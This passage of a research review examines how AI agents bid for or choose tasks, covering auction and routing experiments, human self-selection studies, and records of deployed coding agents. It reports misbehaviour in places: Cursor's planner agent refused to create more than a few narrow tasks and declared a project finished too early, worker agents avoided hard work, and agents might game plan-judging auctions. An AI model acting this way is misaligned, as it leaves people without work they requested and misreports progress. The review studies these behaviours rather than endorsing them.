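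Giving each model a summary of its past results barely changed average profit, which fell from $0.085 to $0.082 per task, but it shifted work from Gemini to OpenAI's models. Fradkin attributes the flat profit to a lack of information about individual tasks.

### A live trial on 50 tasks

Fradkin and Krishnan also let the six models compete for 50 of the tasks. Each model stated the payment it wanted and its chance of success. The system then calculated a score for each bid:

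score = p × (value of the task − payment) − (1 − p) × penalty − expected cost

The model with the highest score wrote one fix without being able to run the tests. If the fix failed, the next-best bidder got a second and final try.

This formula rewards confidence twice, because a higher p gives more weight to the benefit and less to the penalty. The researchers made the penalty larger for more confident bidders, but not by enough to offset this. When a model raises its self-estimate from 60% to 90%, its penalty grows by about 27%, but the stated chance of incurring it falls by 75%.

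| Setup | Tasks solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Six models bidding | 29 |
| Six models bidding, second run | 23 |
| Six models bidding, each with a summary of its past results | 28 |
| Six models, with a central router choosing | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 24 |

The central router was a single call to GPT-5.2-pro, which assigned the work using the task descriptions and information about the available models. With these assignments, the models solved four more tasks than in the second bidding run and two fewer than in the first.

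The two bidding runs used nominally the same setup, but their results differed by six tasks. That is as large as any difference in the table, so the trial can't show whether bidding is better or worse than a central router, or whether the summaries helped. The bidding runs solved 26 tasks on average, one fewer than the router. The first run's lead over GPT-5.2 alone could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.3).

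Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the second run's poor result mainly to Gemini, which bid aggressively, won many tasks and did poorly on them. The theory predicts this, but Gemini also took part in the first run, which had the best result. The allocation method mattered less than the agents' tools. GPT-5.2 solved 37 of the same 50 tasks when it could run tests and revise its work.

They suggest combining bids with central information in a "scoring auction", which gives less weight to bids from agents with a poor record of predicting their own success.

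### Picking the most confident model

A simpler system has several models answer a question and keeps the answer from the most confident one. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb tested this in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) with eight small models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to its own answer, not as a self-estimate made before the task. Their four datasets cover science questions (ARC-Challenge), choosing the most likely continuation of a text (HellaSwag), school arithmetic (GSM8K) and academic subjects (MMLU).

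| Accuracy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 87.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 60.7% |
| Most confident model | 86.0% | 64.0% | 54.5% | 58.0% |
| Most confident model after calibration | 87.7% | 67.3% | 58.5% | 60.7% |
| Best router that sees only the question | 88.7% | 68.3% | 67.5% | 63.0% |
| At least one of the eight models right | 97.0% | 93.7% | 86.0% | 91.3% |

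Picking the most confident model did worse than the best single model on all four datasets, but the difference was statistically significant only on GSM8K. Out of 200 GSM8K questions, the method corrected 16 of the best model's errors but got 39 wrong that the best model had answered correctly.

Two of the other losses may be due to rounding. According to an appendix, storing confidence to four decimal places turned about a third of the values into exactly 1, which created false ties for the most confident model. With unrounded values, the method matched the best single model on ARC-Challenge (87.3%) and slightly beat it on HellaSwag (67.0%), but still scored one point lower on MMLU. In this study, then, the method clearly hurt scores on arithmetic and had little effect elsewhere.

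Shihab and colleagues blame the weakest models, which they describe as the worst calibrated. A weak model that is confidently wrong can displace a strong one that is right. Their data on ARC-Challenge fit this explanation fairly well, because the two weakest models had the largest calibration errors, at 27 and 37 points, compared with 11 for the best model. But on MMLU, Mistral-7B had the largest error, 46 points, even though it was more accurate than two models with errors of about 30 points. The comparison also leaves out GSM8K, the only dataset with a clear loss, so the cause of that loss remains uncertain.

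The last row of the table seems to show that a perfect router could gain 10 to 31 points over the best single model. The best actual router gained 1.4 to 2.6 points, and the researchers' strictest test, which covered 11 routing policies, could not rule out that even the best of them gained nothing. Part of the gap may be impossible to close, because if eight models guessed at random on a four-option question, at least one would be right 90% of the time, and no router could predict which. This guessing problem applies to every dataset in the table except GSM8K.

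### Correcting the bids

One remedy is to correct each agent's bids before comparing them, which can change the winner when some agents are more overconfident than others.

Agora, a system by Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, works this way. A planner splits a question into steps, and each candidate model states its confidence that it can do a step. The system adjusts this figure using the model's past results on similar tasks, then calculates:

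bid = (corrected confidence)^γ − β × cost

The exponent γ is between 0 and 1 and reduces the importance of small differences at high confidence. The weight β sets how much cost counts. In the main tests β was 0.001, so cost mattered only when the candidates' confidence levels were almost equal.

Zhou and colleagues tested the auction with two candidate models per benchmark, with and without the correction:

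| Benchmark | Best single model | Auction with raw confidence | Auction with corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (questions about scientific papers) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

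The auction did worse than the best single model on four of the five benchmarks when it used raw confidence, but better on all five when it used corrected confidence. On MuSiQue, a further test in which each question requires several linked facts, the auction scored 51.4 with raw confidence and 54.3 with corrected confidence, compared with 44.1 for the single model.

Some of these gains are small or have other causes. AIME has only 30 problems, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 points. On MMLU-Pro, splitting questions into steps raised accuracy from 68.1% to 70.0% without any auction. The 71.9% score with the auction also depends on a second correction, which the researchers updated by telling the system whether its answers were right. Without that correction the system scored 70.7%, so the auction added only 0.7 points to the gain from splitting questions into steps.

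The large gain on SPIQA is more informative. Its questions require a model to find the right figure or table in a paper and then reason about it. Grok found the right item 85% of the time and Qwen 67%, but Qwen was better at reasoning. The auction gave Grok 81% of the searches and Qwen about a third of the reasoning, mostly on harder questions. An auction helps most when the candidates have different strengths and their bids reflect those strengths.

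The correction also depends on the data used to fit it. Zhou and colleagues fitted it to public benchmarks with known answers, which included competition programming but no scientific programming. They think this is why the gain on SciCode was only 0.2 points.

The second correction is fitted to auction results, which exist only for winning bids. It can therefore correct for the extra optimism of winners as well as for each agent's general overconfidence. But an agent that bids too low and never wins provides no data for it.

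### Bidding with plans

Instead of asking agents for a number, a system can ask how they would do the task and judge the answer. Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, tested this with four Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each agent writes a short plan, and the system estimates two things:

- cost: the agent's price per token times the length of its plan, because long plans tend to mean long and unreliable work
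- value: scores from 0 to 5 given by all four agents, including the one that wrote the plan, combined with a measure of how varied the plan's wording is

The plan with the lowest cost minus value wins. Cheaper agents that lost can then look at winning and losing plans from similar past auctions and submit a better one.

Alazraki and colleagues used 753 tasks and measured difficulty by how long human experts needed, from a few seconds to an hour. On the easiest tasks, the smallest model's success rate was about 90% of the largest model's. On the hardest, it was 25% of the largest model's for web research and 17% for coding. Sending a hard task to a small agent because it is overconfident would therefore greatly reduce the chance of success.

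The auction avoided most of this damage. It succeeded on 67.3% of research tasks and 61.1% of coding tasks, compared with 63.8% and 58.4% for the largest model alone. It also lowered the price per token by 42% on research tasks and 25% on coding tasks. Without the chance to revise plans, its success rates were 66.4% and 59.9%, still above the largest model's. The evidence is weaker for the hardest research tasks, where the gain was about one task out of 32.

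Three routers that chose a model from the task description alone did no better overall than the largest model. One of them saved a lot of money on coding but solved only 6% of the hardest tasks, compared with 23% for the largest model. A system that tried models in order of price and stopped when it judged an answer reliable also did badly, and on coding it cost more than the largest model. This weakens the case for trying a cheap agent first, since the savings depend on recognizing bad answers.

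These results support the idea that agents can give a router information it lacks, but it came from their plans rather than their stated confidence. Self-assessment still helped, because removing each agent's score for its own plan made the results worse.

The stored examples record which plans won the auction, not which led to a successful result, so an agent could learn to write plans that appeal to the judges without doing better work. There was no sign of this in the experiment, where success rates rose slightly when agents could revise their plans.

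### Routing on predicted scores

A router can also assign work without using the agents' own assessments of their ability. *CARGO* (Barrak, Fourati and colleagues, 2025) tested one such router, also called CARGO, with four models from around early 2025. The router predicts how well each model will answer a prompt and chooses the model with the highest prediction, unless the second-highest is close, in which case a second program decides between the two. "Confidence" here means the gap between the router's two highest predictions, so an overconfident model can't get more work by overstating its ability.

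The first program alone picked the best of the four models for 58.4% of prompts, and adding the second raised this to 76.4%. Always choosing DeepSeek V3, the most frequent winner, would have been right about 37% of the time. The improvement came mainly from handing nearly every prompt to the second program. At a setting that reached 76.0%, the first program was confident enough to decide only about 5% of prompts itself.

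These figures measure how often the router found the best answer, not its success rate. The router is scored correct for picking the best of four failed answers and wrong for picking the second-best of four good ones. The same four models judged the answers, although their top choices agreed fairly well with those of two human reviewers.

A router like this doesn't use the models' self-estimates, so it has none to correct. But its highest prediction still tends to be too high, because of the optimizer's curse, and each model's record still covers only the tasks the router sent it.

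### Language models and the winner's curse

Experiments with ordinary auctions suggest that language models don't allow enough for the winner's curse when they bid against each other.

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran auctions for a prize worth the same unknown amount to every bidder. Each bidder saw an estimate that could be up to $20 too high or too low. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. The models bid close to their estimates and made no allowance for the fact that the winner's estimate was probably too high. As the number of bidders rose from two to six, the typical winner's profit fell and losses became more common.

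The number of bidders matters here as it does for oil leases. If every bidder simply bids its estimate, the average errors in the two highest bids are:

| Bidders | Error in the highest bid | Error in the second-highest bid |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +$6.67 | −$6.67 |
| 3 | +$10.00 | $0 |
| 4 | +$12.00 | +$4.00 |
| 6 | +$14.29 | +$8.57 |

The winner pays the second-highest bid, so on average it makes $6.67 against one rival, breaks even against two and loses $8.57 against five. If it had to pay its own bid, it would lose money even against one rival. Shah and colleagues found that the winner's curse was worse when winners paid their own bids for all five models they tested, including GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model that bid almost perfectly when each bidder knew what the prize was worth to it.

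*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, a study of ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents in similar auctions, found that the agents did bid somewhat below their estimates. But they still bid too aggressively when their estimates were high, and so suffered the winner's curse. Showing them the results of past auctions made the curse less severe. Agents that learn whether they succeeded at the tasks they won might improve in the same way.

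In these auctions, the experimenters supplied the estimates and set the size of the errors. Agents bidding for tasks produce their own estimates, which may be too high even without competition. Neither MarketBench nor Agora separates this overconfidence from the effect of competition, because MarketBench's simulated auctions had one bidder and Agora's correction can reduce both. A direct test would vary the number of bidders while keeping the tasks and the agents' abilities the same. If winners overestimated themselves more as bidders were added, competition would be making the problem worse.

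## Experiments on people who choose their own tasks

Researchers have studied self-selection in people for decades, sometimes with designs that are still rare in tests of AI agents. In the most useful designs, researchers also measure how people do on options they didn't choose, or on options assigned at random.

### Overestimating the chosen option

People are more likely to choose an option if they have overestimated it. In *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, Jordan Tong, Daniel Feiler and Anastasia Ivantsova ran four studies on whether people allow for this. Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm* describes one of them, in which participants read listing sheets for houses that had recently sold. They picked the house they thought had sold for the most, then estimated its price. Their estimates for the chosen houses were significantly too high compared with their estimates for single houses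 assigned at random.

The random houses show that people don't simply overestimate all house prices. In a later experiment, participants overestimated the houses they went on to choose even before choosing them, so people raising their estimates of what they have already chosen can't fully explain the effect.

The overestimates grew when the options were close in value, when their values were more uncertain and when there were more of them, as the optimizer's curse predicts. A test similar to the one on the number of options is still missing for auctions among agents, although here one person compared several options, whereas in an auction several bidders compete.

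*From Noise to Bias* extends the idea to new products in five experiments. Its explanation is that people form a noisy impression of noisy market information and use that impression directly as their forecast. Their forecasts are then right on average for products considered in isolation but too high for the products they choose to launch.

This effect should also occur in AI agents, because it requires only noisy estimates and a choice based on them. A researcher could repeat the house experiment with an agent by letting it choose 50 tasks from a long list, assigning it another 50 at random, and comparing its overconfidence on the two sets.

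### Backing one's own answers

In *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) tested whether people who reason badly hold back when they are free to. Their 2,153 online participants worked on 15 problems that often cause well-known errors, such as underestimating compound interest. On average, 28% of participants got each problem right.

After answering each problem, participants in the main experiments chose how strongly to back their own answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. They did this in groups of ten, under one of three sets of rules:

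- Betting: participants bet points on their own answers, and those who were right divided the pool in proportion to their bets. The researchers measured the share of the money bet on the right answer.
- Auction: the five highest bidders paid their bids, and each received 100 points if their own answer was right. The researchers measured the share of winners who were right.
- Committee: participants cast votes for their own answers, and everyone earned more if a larger share of the votes went to the right answer. The researchers measured that share.

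If everyone had bet, bid or voted equally, each of these measures would have matched the group's success rate on average. Any difference was therefore due to self-selection.

| | Betting | Auction | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stake behind right answers | 64.8 | 56.4 | 75.0 |
| Average stake behind wrong answers | 47.4 | 43.6 | 57.9 |
| Average effect on error | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
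| Problem with the best result | Compound interest | Compound interest | Compound interest |
| Problem with the worst result | Bidding for a company | Bidding for a company | Predicting how incentives change others' behavior |

For example, if 30% of a group are right and they bet on average 37% more than the others, they place 37% of the money. The 37% difference in bets comes from the table's betting column, which pools all 15 problems. People were more confident on easier problems, so the difference within a typical problem was probably smaller.

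For betting and committees, the improvement from self-selection is:

improvement = covariance of stake and chance of being right / average stake

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The same formula gives an agent's selection gap if the stake is 1 for each task it attempts and 0 for each it declines. In the earlier 100-task example, the covariance is 0.075 and the average stake is the coverage, 0.75. Dividing the first by the second gives a gap of 10 points.

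Self-selection greatly reduced errors about compound interest but barely affected base-rate neglect, the error of ignoring how common something is when judging how likely it is. It made the error worse in the company problem, a version of the winner's curse. In that problem, people who bid wrongly for the company then bet slightly more on their answers than people who bid correctly.

Self-selection reduced error more on problems where people who were right were also more confident. Enke and colleagues asked a separate group of 334 people to state their chance of being right on each problem. The correlation between confidence and success ranged from −0.13 to 0.39 across the 15 problems and was negative for six. It predicted well how much self-selection reduced error on each problem (r = 0.76). The relationship was stronger (r = 0.93) among people who both stated their confidence and chose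 a stake, partly because both measures came from the same people.

People were overconfident on average on all 15 problems, but the amount of overconfidence was only weakly related to the improvement, and the relationship wasn't statistically significant. This is because the same five people win the auction if every bidder becomes more confident and bids 10 points more.

This part of the result also applies to an auction among agents, but not to an agent that accepts every task above a fixed threshold. Raising all of that agent's self-estimates is like lowering its threshold, which changes its observed reliability.

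Enke and colleagues compared different people on the same problem, while most of the agent studies compared the same agent on different tasks. An agent with a high AUROC across tasks might choose well from a task list, but its confidence could still be useless for deciding whether it or another agent should get a particular task. The participants had also already answered each problem when they chose a stake, so their choices were more like an agent deciding whether to submit finished work than deciding whether to start.

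Predicting when self-selection will help is hard. Enke and colleagues asked 38 researchers, most of them specialists in behavioral or experimental economics, to predict some of the auction results, and the researchers generally expected self-selection to reduce errors more than it did. Self-selection may help less on problems with a tempting wrong answer that many people give confidently. The evidence for this is tentative because it comes from only nine of the problems, but language models can also agree on the same wrong prediction. Before a system gives work to its most confident agent, its designers should check that more confident agents do better on that type of task.

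### Entering a competition

In a 1999 experiment, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo had participants decide whether to enter a market in which only the top-ranked entrants could make money. In some rounds, rank depended on skill, such as a participant's score on a trivia quiz, and in others on chance. More people entered when rank depended on skill, and the increase was larger among those who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter.

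Camerer and Lovallo attributed this to "reference group neglect". Collins explains in *Overconfidence* that the volunteers seemed to forget that the other participants had also volunteered because they thought they were skilled.

Suppose the top 4 of 12 entrants make money, and one entrant is better at trivia than 75% of the general public. Against 11 random members of the public, this entrant would finish between third and fourth on average. But if the other 11 all come from the half of the public that is better at trivia, this entrant would beat only half of them on average and finish between sixth and seventh.

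Later work has weakened the case that overconfidence caused the extra entry:

- In the sessions without self-selected volunteers, entrants still made money on average when skill decided their rank, so they may have been right to enter.
- Errors in judging their own skill will lead some people to enter and fail, even if people underrate themselves on average.
- Most of the original sessions included only men. Researchers who repeated the experiment with men and women in every session couldn't reproduce the main result. Self-selection led to less entry in their version, because the women who volunteered did worse on the quiz and sensibly entered less often.

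Collins describes a 2007 experiment by Moore and colleagues in which too many people entered markets that looked easy and too few entered markets that looked hard. This is compatible with the hard-easy effect, in which people overestimate themselves most on hard tasks, because a person can overestimate their own score and still underestimate their rank. Someone who expects 5 out of 10 on a hard quiz and gets 3 is overconfident about their score, but will stay out of the competition if they expect everyone else to get 6.

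The distinction matters for AI agents because only some of their choices depend on rank. An agent that takes a bug from a list succeeds if its fix works, however well other agents would have done. If it is paid only for producing the best of several fixes, it also has to judge its rivals, who may have entered because the task suits them. If agents made the same mistake as people, they would enter such contests too often, mostly when the task looks easy. There seems to be no comparable test on agents, so it isn't clear whether they make this mistake.

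### Choosing exam questions

Some exams let students choose which questions to answer, which is closer to an agent choosing from a task list. Students who choose different questions in effect take different exams. Examiners normally adjust scores when one version of an exam is harder than another, but the usual methods don't strictly apply when students choose the version. Wainer, Wang and Thissen (1991), in *How Well Can We Equate Test Forms That Are Constructed by Examinees?*, studied this problem using the Advanced Placement chemistry exam, which American high school students can take for college credit.

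*Problem Choice by Test Takers* (Linn, Betebenner and Wheeler, 1998) analyzes an Oregon state test in which students chose one of two long problems. Scores differed depending on which problem a student chose, but exam results alone don't show whether one problem was harder, weaker students preferred it, or both. A log of tasks that agents chose has the same ambiguity.

Wang, Wainer and Thissen resolved it with an experiment they called "choose one, answer all". They showed 225 students pairs of questions, asked which one in each pair they would rather answer, then made them answer both. *A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice* (Pena, Costa and Oliveira, 2018) describes a pair in which one question was much harder than the other. Only 20% of the students preferred the harder question, and they did far better on the easier one. The students who preferred the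 easier question did better on both than those students did.

The numbers in this example are invented but follow the same pattern. Of 100 students, 80 choose the easy question and 20 choose the hard one. An ordinary exam would not provide the figures in italics.

| Success rate | Students who chose the easy question | Students who chose the hard question | All students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 85% | *65%* | *81%* |
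| Hard question | *25%* | 15% | *23%* |

An ordinary exam would show an 85% success rate on the easy question and 15% on the hard one, which would exaggerate the difference in difficulty. The two groups of students would also appear to differ by 70 points, although they differ by only 20 points on the easy question and 10 on the hard one.

Together, the students succeed on 71% of the questions they choose. They would succeed on 52% if they answered both, so choosing raises the observed rate by 19 points. But they would succeed on 81% if they all chose the easy question.

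The hard question accounts for 20% of the answers but 59% of the failures. The real pair of questions therefore offers some support for the second claim, that mistaken choices lead to failures on hard tasks. But it is only one pair, and the students' preferences don't show how likely they thought they were to succeed. The finding that weaker students made worse choices may be more general, since Pena and colleagues cite other studies with similar results. Those results suggest that stronger students are better at telling which questions are hard.

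Thissen, Wainer and Wang concluded from such an experiment that a fair test can allow choice only "when it is unnecessary" (*On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*, 1993). To adjust the scores, examiners need to know how students would have done on the questions theyَskipped. Examiners can estimate this from the chosen questions if students can't tell which questions suit them, but then the students gain nothing from choosing. The same is true of Agent A in the earlier comparison, which chose at random.

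The errors can spread beyond the chosen questions. Pena and colleagues report simulations by Eric Bradlow and Neal Thomas with 5,000 students, 50 compulsory questions and 75 pairs of optional questions, where students chose one question from each pair. When students could tell which questions they would get right, a standard statistical model underestimated the difficulty of the optional questions and, to a lesser extent, the compulsory ones. Adding compulsory tasks to an agent's record therefore doesn't solve the problem if the analyst pools them with the chosen tasks and ignores how the agent chose.

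In *Choosing*, Thissen and Wainer (1992) argued that a student's choice of questions alone may measure proficiency as reliably as grading the answers. An agent's refusals could be similarly informative, but only if the system records every task it offers the agent.

The "choose one, answer all" design should work even better with agents than with students. Wainer and Thissen (1994), in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, say that a fair exam with a choice of questions requires answers from an unselected group of fully motivated students. But students may not try hard on questions they didn't want, and working on one question can tire them or help them with the next. With agents, a researcher can record one agent's choice, then give the declined task to a fresh copy that doesn't know about the choice. The copy may still not do its best if the agent declined because it objected to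 the task.

### Motives, memory and reputation

Some causes of human overconfidence may not apply to agents. In *When deciding creates overconfidence*, Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025) asked entrepreneurs to accept or reject a hypothetical business, such as one selling a laundry additive. After an introduction, the entrepreneurs read four pieces of information that the researchers had written and pretested to favor neither decision. They tended to interpret the information as support for the decision they were leaning toward. This made them more confident, which led them to distort the next piece more.

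This differs from the selection effect because the entrepreneurs' estimates became less accurate while they were deciding. It could also have contributed to the results of the house experiment. Participants who overestimated a house before choosing it may already have been leaning toward it, even though they had not yet made a decision to justify.

Claude Sonnet models also became more overconfident as they worked on coding tasks, but that doesn't show that they distorted evidence in the same way. Researchers could test for this distortion by giving an agent neutral information about a task after the agent had started to lean toward accepting it.

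People can also stay overconfident despite repeated feedback. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2023), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied managers who competed in repeated tournaments and learned their rank each time. The managers remained overconfident, which the researchers link to biased memories of past results. An agent can instead have an accurate log of its results, like the self-history cards in MarketBench, but without one it starts a session with no memory of its failures.

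Reputation gives people another reason to be selective. A freelancer may turn down a doubtful job because failing could drive away future clients, or take a hard one to impress them. An agent might have learned similar habits from human writing or from its training, but failure has no consequences for it unless its operator imposes a penalty. How often people decline work is therefore a poor guide to how often agents will.

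## Records of working agents, and what they leave out

Two companies have described large software projects in which coding agents chose their own tasks. Neither published success rates by task difficulty, but both explained which tasks the agents took and what happened to the rest.

### Small, safe changes

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, ran hundreds of agents at once on projects such as building a web browser from scratch. At first, the agents had equal status. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock, like the one in Claude Code, stopped two agents from claiming the same task. But agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three.

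Replacing the lock with a simpler mechanism made the system more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead. They worked for long periods without moving the project forward.

Lin's longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, adds that the agents were avoiding conflict with each other. They may have avoided large tasks because a large change touches files that other agents are editing, not because they expected to fail. Cursor didn't report any estimates by the agents of their own chances of success, so we can't tell from its accounts which explanation is right.

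Cursor's remedy was to separate planning from coding, which took several attempts. In one version, a single agent planned the work, supervised the workers and reviewed their code. It sometimes stopped for no clear reason, refused to create more than a few narrow tasks and declared the project finished too early. In the final version, a planner is responsible for the whole goal but writes no code. It creates specific tasks and can give part of the project to a subplanner. Each worker takes one task, completes it without knowing about the larger project and reports back. This system ran for a week and made up to about 1,000 code commits an hour. Cursor also changed its models and instructions during this work, so the new roles may not explain all of the improvement.

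Avoiding hard tasks and overreaching on them affect a success rate differently. Suppose a project needs 10 large features and has an unlimited number of small cleanups. Agents succeed at 95% of cleanups and 40% of features, but they estimate their chance of succeeding at a feature at 80%.

| Team | Attempts | Successes predicted | Successes | Success rate | Features finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
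| Avoids features | 110 cleanups | 104.5 | 104.5 | 95% | 0 |
| Overreaches | 100 cleanups, 10 features | 103 | 99 | 90% | 4 |

The team that overreaches has four unpredicted failures, all on hard tasks. The team that avoids features has no unpredicted failures and a higher success rate, but it hasn't built any of the browser's features. Its record shows this gap only if it also lists the features nobody took. For the same reason, Cursor's remedy could have lowered the agents' success rate while improving the project.

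Cursor's experience is consistent with the evidence that agents are overconfident. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, models judged one job at a time, so inflated estimates led them to accept bad contracts. An agent with a list can compare tasks. Even if it overestimates its chances by 30 percentage points on every task, it still rates the easy ones highest and can take those first. Its overconfidence would start to matter when the easy tasks ran out.

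### When only the hard problem is left

This is roughly what happened in Anthropic's C compiler project in February 2026. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost about $20,000. The finished compiler is 100,000 lines long and can build the Linux operating system.

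No agent was in charge. An agent claimed a task by creating a text file named after it in a shared folder. If two agents chose the same task, the second had to pick another. Agents usually took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. A loop started a new session whenever one ended, so agents couldn't give up on the project.

At first, this worked well. The project had a large suite of tests, so each agent could pick a different failing test and see whether its fix worked. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent moved on to getting a different small open-source program to compile.

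Then the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which was in effect one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 agents was no better than having one.

Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest, chosen at random, with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve at least one of the files compiled with Claude's, and further tests could narrow it down. This let the agents fix different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and the agents needed another technique to find those.

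Both companies' remedies split a large problem into separate tasks, but Cursor used planning agents to do this and Carlini used a test he wrote himself. Carlini's agents also had clear evidence of whether each fix worked, which may be why they kept making progress for so long without a leader. This is only a guess, because the two projects used different models and instructions.

A shared obstacle can also distort a success rate. If all 16 agents fix the same bug, a log of attempts could show 16 successes for one repair, or 15 failures if it counts overwritten work as failed, even though every agent fixed the bug. Counting each distinct task once avoids both errors.

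Success can also be temporary. Near the end, new features often broke parts of the compiler that had worked, until Carlini added stricter checks. Claude also never solved one hard task, which was making its code for an early stage of starting Linux small enough. The compiler calls GCC for that step instead, so checking only whether Linux starts would not reveal the failure.

### Does shared responsibility explain avoidance?

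Lin writes that no agent in Cursor's first design took responsibility for hard problems. This resembles what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which each person in a group does less because someone else might act. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for it in teams of Claude agents.

The main experiments compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. The measure of safety was the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

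Teams did worse on this measure, by about 59 points for Claude Mythos Preview but only 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers used another model to read the agents' transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed that it was missing cases and tried to fix it. Teams were less likely to do these things.

Across the five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. Among runs with the same pattern of testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was 4 points, so these behaviors accounted for 84% of the gap. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the same behaviors accounted for 16% of a 12-point gap, and that share wasn't statistically significant. The researchers didn't assign the behaviors at random, so even the 84% may not be causal.

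Putting one coder in charge of safety, with permission to edit any file, raised the sepsis score by 26 points compared with the ordinary team. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible didn't reliably help. This fits Cursor's finding that a large goal needs one owner. But on the recommender, a safety lead alone raised the score by less than 2 points.

The experiment can't show that diffusion of responsibility makes agents avoid hard tasks, because the manager assigned every coder its task. The neglected work was checking the finished program, which was no single coder's job and not necessarily difficult. Carlini's agents had no leader, yet they went on to harder problems as the easier ones ran out. A direct test would give teams of different sizes the same task list and measure whether an agent in a larger team is less likely to take a hard task.

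### Pull requests

There are much larger records of agents' pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. *AIDev* (2026) includes 932,791 of them from five coding agents. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) sorts a subset of 33,596 by type of task. The subset comes from 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars (a measure of popularity on GitHub) and runs to August 2025.

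| Agent | Pull requests | New features | Bug fixes | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 46% | 20% | 12% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 33% | 40% | 9% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 39% | 26% | 13% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 40% | 27% | 13% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 54% | 25% | 7% |

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that Copilot works on issues that maintainers assign to it, while Devin can explore a project and select tasks itself. Copilot's large share of bug fixes in this table may therefore reflect what maintainers ask for rather than Copilot's preferences. The dataset doesn't separate the tasks Devin selected from those its users gave it.

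The denominator here is the number of pull requests opened, so it excludes tasks that an agent declined or abandoned before proposing a change. The dataset can therefore show what share of proposed changes maintainers merged, but not coverage or full-set reliability.

Researchers often calculate rates from an even smaller set of records. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) kept 7,156 of the 33,596 pull requests, requiring that each be closed, belong to a permissively licensed project, and have a review or comment from someone other than its creator. Devin's acceptance rate in this group was 61.6%. The paper warns that differences between agents may reflect where people used the agents rather than what the agents can do.

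Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents' public activity, reports that people merged 60.3% of the 63,599 pull requests Devin produced over eight weeks in summer 2026. About 95% of the merged ones had no GitHub review beforehand, so a study that kept only reviewed pull requests might now leave out most of Devin's merged work. A merge is also weak evidence that a change works when nobody has reviewed it.

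*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes research on rejected pull requests. Maintainers accept agents' pull requests less often than people's, and they merge large changes less often than small ones. If size roughly measures difficulty, this gives some support to the claim that failures cluster on hard tasks. But reviewers abandoned many of the rejected pull requests, and a large change takes longer to review even if it is correct. An agent that makes only small, safe changes would therefore have a higher merge rate, both because its tasks are easier and because its changes take less time to review.

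### Confidence before starting

Some coding agents rate their chances of completing a task before they begin. Cognition, the company behind Devin, announced in May 2025 that Devin would mark its confidence as green, yellow or red. The announcement did not include the success rate for each color or a list of the tasks that users withdrew after seeing yellow or red. Researchers could use these data to study task selection in ordinary use.

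Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* describes a method for estimating how much work Devin does, which would also leave out many failures. The method counts a session with pull requests only if someone merged at least one. Among sessions without pull requests, a program removes those it classifies as unproductive, which is 1% to 20% of sessions, depending on the customer. Cognition also discards sessions in which Devin lacked the access it needed or a user never answered its question. These exclusions are reasonable for measuring output, since failed sessions add nothing to it. But the remaining sessions can't give a success rate, because many of the failures are missing from the total.

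Google has published a much more informative record. In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that decides whether Google's repair agent should try to fix a bug. A small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the bug report and estimates the probability that the agent will succeed. The agent, which runs on the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempts the bug only if that probability is at least 50%. The estimate comes from a separate model rather than the agent itself, but it is made before the work starts.

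For the test, the researchers had the agent attempt all 174 bugs 20 times each, so they also knew the results for bugs the filter would have declined.

| | All bugs | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs | 174 | 38 | 136 |
| Success rate per attempt | 11% | 21% | 9% |
| Bugs fixed at least once in 20 attempts | 47 | 17 | 30 |

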